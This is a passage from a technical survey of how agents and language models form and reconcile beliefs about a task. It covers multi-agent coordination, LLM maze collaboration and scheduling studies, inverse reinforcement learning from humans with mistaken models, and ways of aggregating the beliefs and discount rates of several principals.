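| New method, δ = 0.1 | 25% | 12.5% | −7.45 ± 0.42 |
| New method, δ = 0.05 | 25% | 62.5% | −7.42 ± 0.39 |

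The new method comes close to full sharing with an eighth of the communication. However, the differences in return are much smaller than the spread, and one version scores better than full sharing, probably by chance. The robots still chose different joint actions in a quarter of the rounds. That isn't surprising, because with ε at 0.8 an action needs only a 20 per cent chance of being best. The abstract's claim that the method outperforms the state of the art seems too strong for these numbers.

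It isn't clear how well the method would scale. If two agents have two yes-or-no readings each, there are 4 × 4 = 16 combinations to consider, and with ten each there are about a million. Shimron and Indelman reduce the work by reusing calculations when the reward depends only on the state, but the number of combinations stays the same. They leave larger teams to future work, along with plans that adapt to later observations.

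### Two language models and one maze

The robots share a numerical model and know that they share it. Language models that work together usually don't share a model in this way, so they have to settle everything by talking. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested how well they do this. Two language models each received a copy of the same six-by-six maze with about half the cells hidden. Different cells were hidden on each copy, so the two copies together showed the whole maze. The models had up to 50 turns and had to make one move at a time, agreeing on each. They could talk in any format, and another language model, GPT-4.1, later extracted the route from the transcript.

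Each of 32 models also solved mazes alone, once with the full map and once with both half-maps. These solo runs help separate difficulty with mazes, or with combining two maps, from difficulty working with a partner. Davidson and colleagues score a run by the fraction of the shortest route the models covered, so a score of 1 means they reached the goal.

Working alone, most models could at least partly solve the mazes, and half were nearly perfect with the full map. About a third did much worse when given two half-maps instead. Nearly all did worse again when they had to work with a copy of themselves, though the size of the drop varied widely. When two different models were paired, the results depended on which one wrote the first message.

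| First model | Second model | Average score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| o3 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | o3 | 0.62 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |

All 32 models are from 2025 or earlier. At this size, GPT-5 did almost as well working with a copy of itself as it did alone, so newer models may do better than most of the 32.

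Communication can be incomplete even when agents talk freely. In one failed conversation, two copies of Grok 3, a model from xAI, exchanged coordinates that the first meant as row then column and the second read as column then row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so nothing alerted them to the misunderstanding. The first copy also wrongly reported that a cell hidden on its own map was open. But even if it had reported only what it could see, the second copy would have applied the report to the wrong cell. In POMDP terms, a message is an observation, and the second agent had the wrong observation model for it.

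Stronger models tended to prevent this. When o3 went first, it sent its map, defined the coordinates, asked for the missing cells and proposed a move. GPT-4.1-mini explained its symbols but not its coordinates. A single opening message from o3 considerably improved the results of two weaker models, even though o3 had seen only half the maze. When o3 joined later, it helped less, partly because it tended to copy the style of the weaker model.

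Across 53 pairings, the average score was strongly correlated (0.69) with how much the models did to establish a shared picture, for example by agreeing on the start and merging their maps. This is only a correlation, and language models did the labelling. The task instructions may also have made matters worse by giving the models a reason not to send a map, since the models were told in bold type that the game was timed and that they should hurry up. The solo players got the same instruction but had no partner to send a map to.

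### What the models disagreed about

Davidson and colleagues also analysed disagreements in 2,628 of these conversations, using 13 models. They call a disagreement factual if it concerns what is in a cell or whether a move is legal, and non-factual if it concerns strategy or the meaning of terms, such as the order of coordinates. About half the conversations contained a disagreement, and some contained both kinds.

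They report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If two different models disagreed in half their conversations, the odds of disagreement would be 1. An odds ratio of 0.60 would lower them to 0.6, a probability of about 38 per cent. The first row below compares identical models with different ones, and the others compare strong or weak models with medium ones.

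| | Any disagreement | Factual | Non-factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical models | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Strong model goes first | 0.93 | 0.59 | 1.44 |
| Strong model goes second | 1.16 | 1.02 | 1.61 |
| Weak model goes first | 0.69 | 0.60 | 1.13 |
| Weak model goes second | 0.88 | 1.06 | 1.30 |

The last two columns cover only the 1,472 conversations in which the models disagreed about something. Identical models disagreed less often than different models. When they did disagree, they were less likely to have a factual dispute (0.66) and about equally likely to have a non-factual one (0.97). Davidson and colleagues conclude that identical models disagree less often but not about different things. The 0.97 supports the second part of that conclusion, but the 0.66 doesn't, because it means that identical models' disagreements were less often about facts.

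Two copies of one model that have seen different halves of a maze are about as close as language models get to Aumann's case, so it makes sense that they have fewer factual disputes. It is more surprising that they have any, because both half-maps are accurate and so cannot contradict each other. A factual dispute can arise only if a model misreads its own map, misunderstands a message or loses track of where it is.

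Two language models can disagree about strategy without either making a mistake. If each sees only half of a maze, one may see an open path to the right while the other sees one going down, and each may choose the best move based on its half. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing their maps before they choose.

Strong models had a higher share of non-factual disagreements than medium ones, with odds ratios of 1.44 and 1.61. Their overall rate of disagreement was close to that of medium models, so they probably had more disputes about strategy or terms per conversation, as well as fewer factual ones. Davidson and colleagues call this a shift in sophistication. But the odds ratios for weak models are also above 1, which suggests that the share is lowest for medium models rather than rising steadily with capability. Of these four odds ratios, only the 1.61 is significant at the 5 per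 cent level.

The labels are uncertain too. The two language models that labelled the conversations agreed fairly well on whether there was a factual dispute, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). For non-factual disputes, the kappa was only 0.48.

### From a correct belief to a plan

Sharing a map only helps if the models can infer what their partner is missing and use that in choosing their actions. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested these two abilities separately in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*. In their scheduling task, five people have to fit five meetings into 16 time slots. Some of their commitments can be moved for a penalty, and others can't be moved at all. Everyone announces their calendar at the start. Then two people each learn that one of their movable commitments is fixed. In the public version they tell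 the whole group, and in the private version they tell only one other person.

A language model reads the whole story. In one request, it states what each person believes about all five calendars, with 80 entries per person. In a separate request, it gives the lowest-cost schedule for each person based on what that person knows. If a person hasn't heard that a slot is blocked, their schedule should be allowed to use that slot, even though it would fail in reality. A program checks every schedule and computes the lowest possible cost.

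In the 91 stories that all six models completed, each model had to state 455 sets of beliefs and find 455 schedules. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, got every set of beliefs right but only 309 of the schedules, or 68 per cent. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model with published weights, got 440 sets of beliefs and 400 schedules right. The 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 got more schedules right (227) than sets of beliefs (66). A schedule may depend on only a few calendar entries, so a model can get it right while being wrong about other entries.

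Much of Claude's poor result probably reflects difficulty with scheduling rather than a failure to use beliefs. Yin and colleagues compared its results with and without the correct beliefs in the prompt on a subset of 335 schedules. Claude found the best schedule in 232 cases without the beliefs, 259 with them written in words and 283 with them written in symbols. The symbolic beliefs therefore recovered about half of the schedules Claude had missed. Claude still missed the other half, even though it had all the information it needed.

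Yin and colleagues also checked how often the scheduling task requires a model to consider anyone's perspective. The best schedule for the real calendars was also the best by the person's own beliefs in 466 of 485 cases, because most slots weren't affected by the news. In the remaining 19, the person's mistaken belief made a better schedule seem possible. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got all 19 right, Qwen3.5-27B got 13, and Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 10 each. The two smallest models got none. These cases come from only six tasks, and Yin and colleagues ran each model once, so the ranking could easily change.

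A second task uses a simulated household, in which the language model directs two people, Alice and Bob, who see different rooms and may have outdated beliefs about where objects are. When the prompt included a person's beliefs, five of the six models always correctly said where that person thought an object was, and the sixth missed 2 of 218 questions. Some models still had trouble directing the household in longer episodes. With the beliefs supplied, Qwen3.5-9B completed one of 40 episodes, and in 35 of them it never gave anyone a job. Qwen3.5-27B completed 30, up from 22 without the beliefs. Claude, Gemini and GPT-6.1 Sol completed between 37 and 40 with or without the beliefs.

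Yin and colleagues also tried simple scripts. One that directed people according to their own beliefs completed 42 of 43 episodes, while one that used the true locations completed 13. This fits the idea that a true instruction can be useless to someone who doesn't know what it assumes. But the task's rules partly guarantee the result, because each job must name the place where the person already thinks the object is.

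### A description of behaviour

Neither study of language models involved looking inside the models for a belief that follows Bayes' rule, or for anything like V and Q, so neither shows that a language model contains a POMDP. Yin and colleagues say they use their tests to locate errors in behaviour, not as evidence of separate internal modules. To say that a language model has a subjective task model is to claim that it acts roughly as an agent with that task model would.

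The household results show that this description does not always hold. An agent that planned with a model of Bob would use the same model to report what Bob believes and to decide where to send him. But at 26 of the 218 points tested, Gemini stated all of Alice's and Bob's beliefs correctly in one request and chose the wrong place for a job in another. So the task model that best fits a language model's answers may not best fit its actions. Someone who predicted Claude's schedules from its answers about the calendars would expect no mistakes, but nearly a third of the schedules had mistakes.

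## Inferring a person's model from their actions: experiments with people

In the doughnut and grid experiments, the machine's candidate models included the simulated human's true model, but a real person's model may not match any candidate. Researchers usually approach the problem through inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the reward function that best explains someone's actions. Most of these methods assume the person knows how the world works and acts almost optimally. If the person plans with a wrong model, the error ends up in the estimated reward function.

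The main experiments date from 2015 to 2020. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 is about what such experiments can reveal at all.

### Landing a spacecraft with the wrong physics

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned the usual problem around. They gave people tasks with known goals and used their actions to estimate what they thought the controls did. They assumed that a person in state s chooses action a with probability

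P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s, a′))

Q comes from the person's own transition model, with a small adjustment for the randomness of their later choices. The person therefore makes mistakes, but makes costly ones less often. The method has four steps:

1. Record the person's actions on several tasks whose rewards are known.
2. Propose a transition model, T, that the person might have, and work out Q for each task under it.
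3. Adjust T until the recorded actions are as probable as possible. In practice, the algorithm fits T and Q together and penalises any mismatch between them.
4. To assist, take each action the person chooses, use the fitted T to predict the next state they expect, and carry out the action whose real result is closest to that.

The last step doesn't require knowing the person's goal. If someone presses "left" because they think it moves them up, the assistant moves them up, wherever they are going.

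Several tasks are necessary because a wrong model can easily fit a person's actions in just one. If their only task is to reach a certain square, a model in which every key they pressed would have taken them straight there fits their play very well. In simulations on a seven-by-seven grid, where the user had mixed up the direction keys, the estimate of T improved with more target squares. In another simulation, the user steered a moving object as if it had no inertia, and the method correctly recovered that belief.

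The study with people used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Twelve people played 45 games without help, five at each of nine landing sites, and 45 with help, in varying order. Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of the seven settings that determine the game's physics and looked for the mixture that best explained how people played. Game speed mattered much more than the other six settings, and the best-fitting speed was slower than the real one. Players acted as if gravity and the engines were weaker than they were, and often crashed.

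With help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less (p < 0.0001 for both). They also went from 18 actions a minute to 84, which made it easier to keep the craft steady. The players rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
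| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

The difference in the fourth row is not statistically significant, but the one in the fifth is. So players felt that the game followed their intentions better when the assistant replaced their actions, as one would expect if the assistant had correctly inferred what they meant to do.

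It is less clear that the players believed the game was slow. Someone who knew the true speed but couldn't react in time might play the same way. Reddy and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model because the real one is too much work. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, and the study didn't compare it with an assistant that simply slowed everything down. The players acted as if they had the fitted model, and assistance based on it helped them, but the experiment can't show much more.

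For each player, the assistant also used a model fitted to the unassisted games of earlier players rather than to the player's own. The researchers later fitted a model to that player's own games and checked that it was the same, which suggests that the twelve players shared one error. People who misjudged the game in different ways would be a harder test.

### People who don't maximise the average

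A person can know the odds and still not choose the action with the highest expected reward. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, compared two models of people who face a risk. The first is a noisy maximiser, who chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(θR), where R is the expected reward and θ sets how reliably they choose the better action. The second uses cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics that replaces both rewards and probabilities with distorted versions. For gains, these are

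v(R) = R^α and w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With α below 1, the step from 0 to 20 points counts for more than the step from 85 to 105. Losses have their own versions of both formulas and an extra factor, λ. Here, λ sets how strongly a person feels a loss compared with an equal gain.

In one task, a person and a robot arm stacked cups into a tower. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. A noisy maximiser can't choose the stable tower more than half the time, whatever the value of θ. But if α is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the person treats the 20 per cent chance of success as 26 per cent, which favours the unstable tower, and feels 105 points as only 10.2 and 20 points as 4.5. The unstable tower is then worth 0.26 × 10.2 = 2.7, which is less than 4.5, so the person builds the stable one.

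In an online survey, 50 people watched videos of both towers and said which they would build. Most chose the stable one. In a separate survey, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light on the way to return a rental car. They could stop and pay a fine for being late, or accelerate and risk a $500 ticket. Most said they would stop, even when the light would turn red only 5 per cent of the time and accelerating was better on average. When one option had a much higher expected reward than the other, people chose it in 93 per cent of trials.

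Kwon and colleagues measured how far each model's predicted shares were from the real ones using the logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where lower numbers are better.

| Survey | People | Prospect theory | Noisy maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 30 | −5.7 | −3.3 |
| Cup stacking | 50 | −8.7 | −1.3 |

In the yellow-light scenario, the models performed differently only when the risk was 5 per cent. When it was 95 per cent, stopping was also the better choice on average, and the models performed equally well.

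These scores make prospect theory look better than it is, because it has six adjustable parameters while the noisy maximiser has one, and the researchers appear to have scored the models on the same choices they had fitted them to. In the cup survey, the models had only one proportion to match.

A maze game is a better test because the researchers fitted the models to each of 17 players in one maze and tested them in another. Prospect theory still predicted the players' routes significantly better. Twelve of the 17 players chose a 5 per cent chance of 25 points over a certain 2 points, but 15 of the 17 gave up a higher average reward to avoid a 5 per cent chance of losing 10. A person who only disliked risk wouldn't do both, but someone who overweighted small probabilities might. With γ at 0.6, for example, a 5 per cent chance of a gain counts as 13 per cent.

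Ten people then built towers with the robot in a laboratory. After ten practice rounds, each built one tower with a robot that expected them to maximise their average score and one with a robot that used prospect theory. They built the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials. The first robot often reached for the cup that the person wanted, and had to plan a new movement. With the second robot, people finished significantly faster and the robot's arm travelled a shorter distance. They also felt that the work was more efficient, although their preference for the second robot fell just short of statistical significance. A robot that always predicted the stable tower would presumably have done as well in this task, since the benefit came from that one prediction.

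Kwon and colleagues say that the drivers overestimated the chance of a red light. When the drivers read only that the light would turn red "with some probability", they may have literally overestimated it, which would mean their transition model was wrong. In another question, the same drivers read that the chance was 5 per cent. If they believed this, their transition model was right, and the extra weight they gave to a red light came from their optimality criterion. A driver could stop for either reason, so an observer can't tell which from the choice alone.

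### How a disagreement looks like a different goal

Evans and colleagues used their town with the doughnut shops to study how an observer should interpret other people's choices. The observer considered a range of possible people, who differed in how much they liked each restaurant, which restaurants they thought were open, how steeply they discounted future rewards, whether they foresaw their own temptation, and how randomly they acted. The observer then used Bayes' rule to infer which of them had probably taken the observed route.

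In one test, a person ate at a doughnut shop on two trips out of three. On the other trip, they took a longer route that avoided the shop and ate at the vegetarian café. The observer that included hyperbolic discounting assigned a probability of 0.59 to this person preferring the café. An observer without it inferred that they preferred doughnuts and could explain the café trip only as a random error.

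Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café. This shows only that the method and human judges were similarly divided. It doesn't establish that most people would think the person preferred the café, because the margin of error was 7 percentage points. It also can't show that anyone was right, because the person in the pictures was invented.

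Observers' explanations also depend on what they know about the person's evidence. In one version of the test, the long way round passed a noodle shop that was closed. The person might have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café. A group of 120 people who knew that the person had accurate information and had chosen the café before gave the highest ratings to explanations involving temptation. Other participants, who had none of this background and wrote their own explanations, mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation.

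An observer of the walkers at the river could mistake a disagreement about the river for a difference in goals. The second walker values arriving early at 10 and arriving late at 6, but thinks the ford is passable with probability 0.4, so they take the bridge. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the observer assumes that everyone knows this. The ford would then be worth 7 to someone who values arriving early at 10, more than the bridge's 6, so the observer concludes that this walker must care less about arriving early.

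Allowing for random mistakes doesn't help much. Suppose the observer thinks that walkers take the wrong route one time in ten. Five bridge crossings are then 9⁵, or about 59,000, times as likely from a walker who prefers the bridge as from one who knows the river and prefers the ford. The observer becomes more certain of the wrong goal with each crossing because the walker makes the same error every time. If the observer had started with even odds on the two goals and allowed a 20 per cent chance that the walker underestimated the ford, the probability of the true goal would stay at about 1 in 6 however many more times the walker crossed.

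### Why watching longer doesn't settle it

Even an observer who allows for false beliefs can't always tell which beliefs a person holds. The ford is worth 4 to a walker who thinks it is passable with probability 0.4 and values an early arrival at 10. It is also worth 4 to a walker who knows the probability is 0.7 and values an early arrival at about 5.7. The two walkers behave identically at this river, including how often they make random mistakes, even though the first would rather be early and the second would rather be late.

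Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a problem of too many unknowns. A person can take four actions in each square of the seven-by-seven grid, so knowing exactly how often they take each one gives 49 × 3 = 147 independent numbers. The person's reward function alone has 49 × 4 = 196 unknowns. Their transition model has another 49 × 48 × 4 = 9,408, and the discount factor adds one more.

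Knowing the transition model and the discount factor still leaves the reward function partly open, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also explains. Let h be any function that assigns a number to each state, write the discount factor as λ again, and define a new reward

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + λ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

The new reward adds h(s) when the person enters a state s and subtracts it when they leave. Its only effect is to lower Q by h(s) for every action in state s, so the ranking of the actions stays the same.

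The extra terms cancel only under the T in the formula. If an assistant learned R′ from someone with a mistaken transition model and then planned with the true one, the terms would no longer cancel. The assistant could choose actions that are bad by the person's real reward function, even though R′ explained all of the person's actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a more general result. Their term "planner" covers whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all of the person's biases. If the planner can be anything, every reward function fits every behaviour, because for any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour. This is true even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state.

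The simplest explanation of a person's behaviour may not be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann describe some very simple explanations that are useless. In one, the person wants nothing, and their planner simply produces the behaviour. In another, they get a reward of 1 for whatever they do and always take the highest immediate reward. On that account, the passenger who gives in to the doughnut has done exactly what they wanted. If a reward function and planner fit the behaviour, so do their exact opposites. For example, a passenger who hates doughnuts and always does the worst thing by their own standards would also end up at the doughnut shop. Describing this passenger takes hardly any more information than describing the ordinary one.

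Their proof covers these useless explanations. They conjecture that the explanation people would accept is more complicated, and support this with informal arguments, for example that it has to state how strong each bias is in each situation. Even without this conjecture, the opposite passenger is enough of a problem, because we can't rule that passenger out by simplicity.

### What an observer has to assume

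Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions that no amount of observation can supply, but they think a few such assumptions might be sufficient with enough data. A subjective task model already includes one, that people choose what is best by their own model and criterion. This excludes the passenger who always does the worst thing. But this assumption isn't sufficient if the transition model can be anything, since someone who presses "left" may want to go left, or may want to go right and believe the keys are reversed.

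Reddy and colleagues solved this by fixing the reward. In a simulation, learning the reward and T together worked better than chance but much worse than first estimating T on tasks with known rewards and then using it to find the unknown ones. Games and sports are convenient for this because researchers can assume that players want to win. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study that estimated what professional tennis servers believe about how serve direction affects their chances. The researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game, but they also had to restrict the form the beliefs could take.

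Economists more often fix the transition model by assuming that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. They then remove the ambiguity by assuming that the reward for one action in each state is known. If the assumed reward is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly but still make wrong predictions about a new situation. Assuming correct beliefs also rules out any disagreement about T, so a driver who avoids a road because they wrongly think it is slow would look like one who dislikes the road.

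A less drastic option is to look for a task that the person can't misunderstand. If there were a ferry that everybody knew would arrive early, a walker who values an early arrival at 10 would take it, while one who values it at 5.7 would still use the bridge.

An observer can learn more about a shared reward function from several people who disagree than from one person. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, the behaviour of two agents with the same reward function but different dynamics or discount rates determines that function up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this kind of analysis. In the river example, suppose an observer knows that the two walkers have the same reward function and that their estimates are 0.9 and 0.4. The first takes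 the ford, so an early arrival is worth more than 6/0.9, or about 6.7. The second takes the bridge, so an early arrival is worth less than 6/0.4, or 15. If the walkers had agreed about the river, their choices would have given only one of these limits. But the observer has to know both estimates already, and usually doesn't.

The remaining option is to allow only a few kinds of error. Evans and colleagues considered false beliefs about which restaurants were open and one form of discounting. Kwon and colleagues considered one family of distortions, and Çelikok and colleagues described the human's mistake about diagonal moves with a single number. These restrictions make inference possible, but the observer will mistake any other kind of error for one of the allowed kinds. Testing the fitted model on a new task, as in the maze game, is a reasonable way to check for this problem.

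Recent work relaxes some older assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) deals with agents, like the rover's operator, whose observation model the observer doesn't know. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who are still learning to act well. They prove that an observer can learn the rewards of some kinds of learner, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. This matters for Lunar Lander because the method used there assumed that the players' model of the physics stayed the same for all 45 games.

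An assistant may not always need to find the true explanation. Rawat and Rust cite results from 2021 and 2026 showing that some predictions about new situations are the same under every explanation that fits the person's actions. At the river, both explanations of the second walker predict that the walker will take the bridge again tomorrow. The assistant needs to know which is right only if it might suggest the ferry.

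## Choosing one policy for agents who disagree

Two people's task models may imply different best actions even when both models are known exactly. In the driving examples, a passenger who disagreed with the car could override it. Suppose instead that two people own one machine and have to choose its policy in advance. In economics, the people an agent acts for are called its principals. Which compromise is good depends on whether the principals differ in their beliefs about the world or in how they discount the future.

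### Two beliefs about one river

Alice and Bob own a delivery robot that must choose between a ford and a bridge today and again tomorrow. Both value a fast delivery by the ford at 10, a late one by the bridge at 5 and a failed one at 0. Alice thinks the ford is passable with probability 0.9 on any given day, while Bob thinks the probability is 0.3. Alice would therefore use the ford on both days, and Bob would use the bridge.

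A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for the other. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studies what these policies have in common when each principal judges them by their own model. Each principal j has a POMDP and a utility function Uⱼ, which assigns a number to a whole course of events. The principals have to agree on which actions and observations are possible, but can differ about everything else. Critch shows that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises

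w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some pair of weights that are not negative and add up to 1. Eⱼ is the expected value under principal j's model.

The proof is geometric. Each policy is a point on a graph, with one principal's expected utility on each axis. The machine can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between two policies, so every point on the line between them is also available. The points therefore fill a convex polygon, and every point on its upper right edge maximises some weighted sum of the two utilities.

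Critch then turns the sum into a single planning problem. Imagine that someone tosses a weighted coin before the machine starts and hides the result. With probability w₁, the world follows the first principal's model and U₁ is the utility that counts. Otherwise, the world follows the second principal's model and U₂ counts. The best policy for this imaginary problem is also best for the weighted sum. The machine's observations give it evidence about the coin, so by Bayes' rule

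new weight of principal j ∝ wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations | actions)

where Pⱼ is the probability that principal j's model gave to what the machine has observed. The weight moves towards the principal whose model predicted the observations better.

The sequel, *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), covers the same result and includes the special case of principals with the same beliefs but different utilities. The principals' models then predict equally well, so the weights never change. The machine maximises a fixed weighted sum of utilities, in line with an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

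Alice and Bob are the opposite case, with different beliefs and the same utility, U. The imaginary coin then affects only how the world works, and the sum becomes

w₁E₁[U] + w₂E₂[U] = E[U]

where E is the expected value under a mixture of the two models. Maximising this is ordinary Bayesian planning. The weights are the robot's prior probabilities that Alice's model or Bob's is right, and the shift in weight is ordinary learning.

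With weights of 0.5 each, the robot's probability that the ford is passable is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The ford is therefore worth 6 today, and the robot tries it. If the ford is passable, the weights become proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, or 0.75 and 0.25 after normalizing. The robot's probability that the ford is passable rises to 0.75, and it uses the ford again. If the ford is blocked, the weights become 0.125 and 0.875, the probability falls to 0.375, and the robot takes the bridge tomorrow.

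| Policy | Value to Alice | Value to Bob | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford on both days | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Bridge on both days | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ford today, and again tomorrow unless it was blocked | 17.6 | 7.4 | 12.5 |

Neither Alice nor Bob would learn anything from the first crossing, because each assumes a fixed probability. The robot learns because it uses both models.

One possible compromise is a fair coin toss between Alice's favourite policy and Bob's, which gives Alice 14 and Bob 8. They would both do better with a robot that followed the learning policy with probability 0.75 and otherwise took the bridge on both days, which would give Alice 15.7 and Bob 8.05.

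### When the principals want different things

If Alice and Bob had different utilities, a weight of 0.75 for Alice would make her wishes count three times as much as Bob's. Critch illustrates this with a cake that their robot can split or give to one of them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, and doesn't care what the other gets. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will look red to the robot, while Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green.

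Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 they would get by sharing. A robot that kept equal weights would always split the cake, because two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake is worth only 30. With shifting weights, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 if the cake looks red. Giving her the whole cake then scores 27, compared with 20 for splitting it. Critch proves that no fixed pair of weights can produce this policy.

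The policy is in effect a bet on the colour of the cake. Neither Alice nor Bob cares about the colour, but it determines who eats the cake. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent of this kind and observed it settling such bets in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*.

Both principals accept the bet because each expects to win it. At the ford, Alice expects her weight after the first crossing to average 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125, or about 0.69, and Bob expects the same for his. At least one of them is wrong. In the cake example the loser gets no cake, but at the river the one who is wrong should not mind losing the bet, because the robot still pursues what they want and now has a better idea of how to get it.

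The result assumes that the principals have common knowledge of each other's beliefs and still disagree. By Aumann's theorem, this can't happen if they have the same prior and both update correctly. If Alice and Bob disagree only because Bob has seen the river in flood and Alice hasn't, they should pool what they know before they choose weights, although principals with different utilities might not want to.

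### A patient owner and an impatient one

Suppose Alice and Bob agree about how the world works and have the same reward function, but Alice weights a reward t steps away by 0.9ᵗ and Bob weights it by 0.5ᵗ. Their machine can take a reward of 1 at some step or wait one more step for 1.25. It weights each reward by the average of Alice's and Bob's weights.

| Step at which the 1 is available | Average weight at that step | Average weight one step later | Value of waiting, if taking the 1 counts as 1 |
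|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 1.10 |

If the reward of 1 is available now, the machine takes it. If it will be available at step 5, the machine plans today to wait until step 6 for the 1.25. But if the machine averages again at step 5, it faces the choice in the first row of the table and takes the 1.

Neither owner changes their mind. On the scale of the last column, waiting is worth 1.125 to Alice and 0.625 to Bob at every step. The pair's preference reverses because Bob gives distant steps so little weight that Alice's preferences dominate the average there. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) shows that if a population's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight is exactly 1/(1 + t), the same kind of hyperbolic curve as the doughnut driver's, but with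 γ = 1.

The machine could use a single compromise factor, such as 0.7, which would at least be consistent. But suppose someone offers the pair a gain of 47 now, a loss of 140 at the next step and a gain of 100 at the step after that:

- For Alice, the offer is worth 47 − 0.9 × 140 + 0.81 × 100 = 2.
- For Bob, it is worth 47 − 0.5 × 140 + 0.25 × 100 = 2.
- For the machine, it is worth 47 − 0.7 × 140 + 0.49 × 100 = −2.

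The machine turns down an offer that both its owners want. Jackson and Yariv prove that a similar offer exists for any collective discount factor that doesn't belong to a member of the group. They show that if a group's utility function is smooth, respects unanimous preferences and is time-consistent, it must be dictatorial, meaning that it follows one member's preferences and ignores everyone who discounts differently. This holds even if all the members have the same reward function, but it depends on streams of rewards over several steps. If every choice were between single rewards at different times, a compromise discount factor would never overrule a unanimous group.

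The journal version of the paper, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), shows that non-dictatorial voting methods lead to intransitive choices, so a group might prefer plan A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Jackson and Yariv also tested how people make such choices for others. Participants chose between streams of payments for people with different discount factors. To avoid real delays, the researchers used tokens whose colour represented the time of payment and whose exchange rate represented the discount, so the participants' own impatience had no obvious way to affect the results. Three quarters still favoured immediate payments in the way the theory predicts, and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent. About a third acted as if they were maximising the total, and the others also seemed to care about inequality.

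### Keeping to the plan

There is a way out if the weights are allowed to change. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines two requirements. One is that the group carries out its own plans. The other is that it ranks future rewards in the same way at every date. If the group gives up the second requirement, it can satisfy the first by making each member's weight at step t proportional to

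wᵢλᵢᵗ

where λᵢ is the member's discount factor. By step 5, Alice's weight has risen to 0.95 and Bob's has fallen to 0.05. Waiting is then worth 1.25 × (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 1.10, as it was in the original plan, so the machine waits.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) reaches the same rule for reinforcement learning. Its example is an agent with two objectives, play and work. Each day of play gives a reward of 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, while each day of work gives 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3, and playing for one day before working forever is worth 3.2, so the agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. If it adds up the objectives afresh each day, it makes the same decision every day and plays forever, which is worth only 1.

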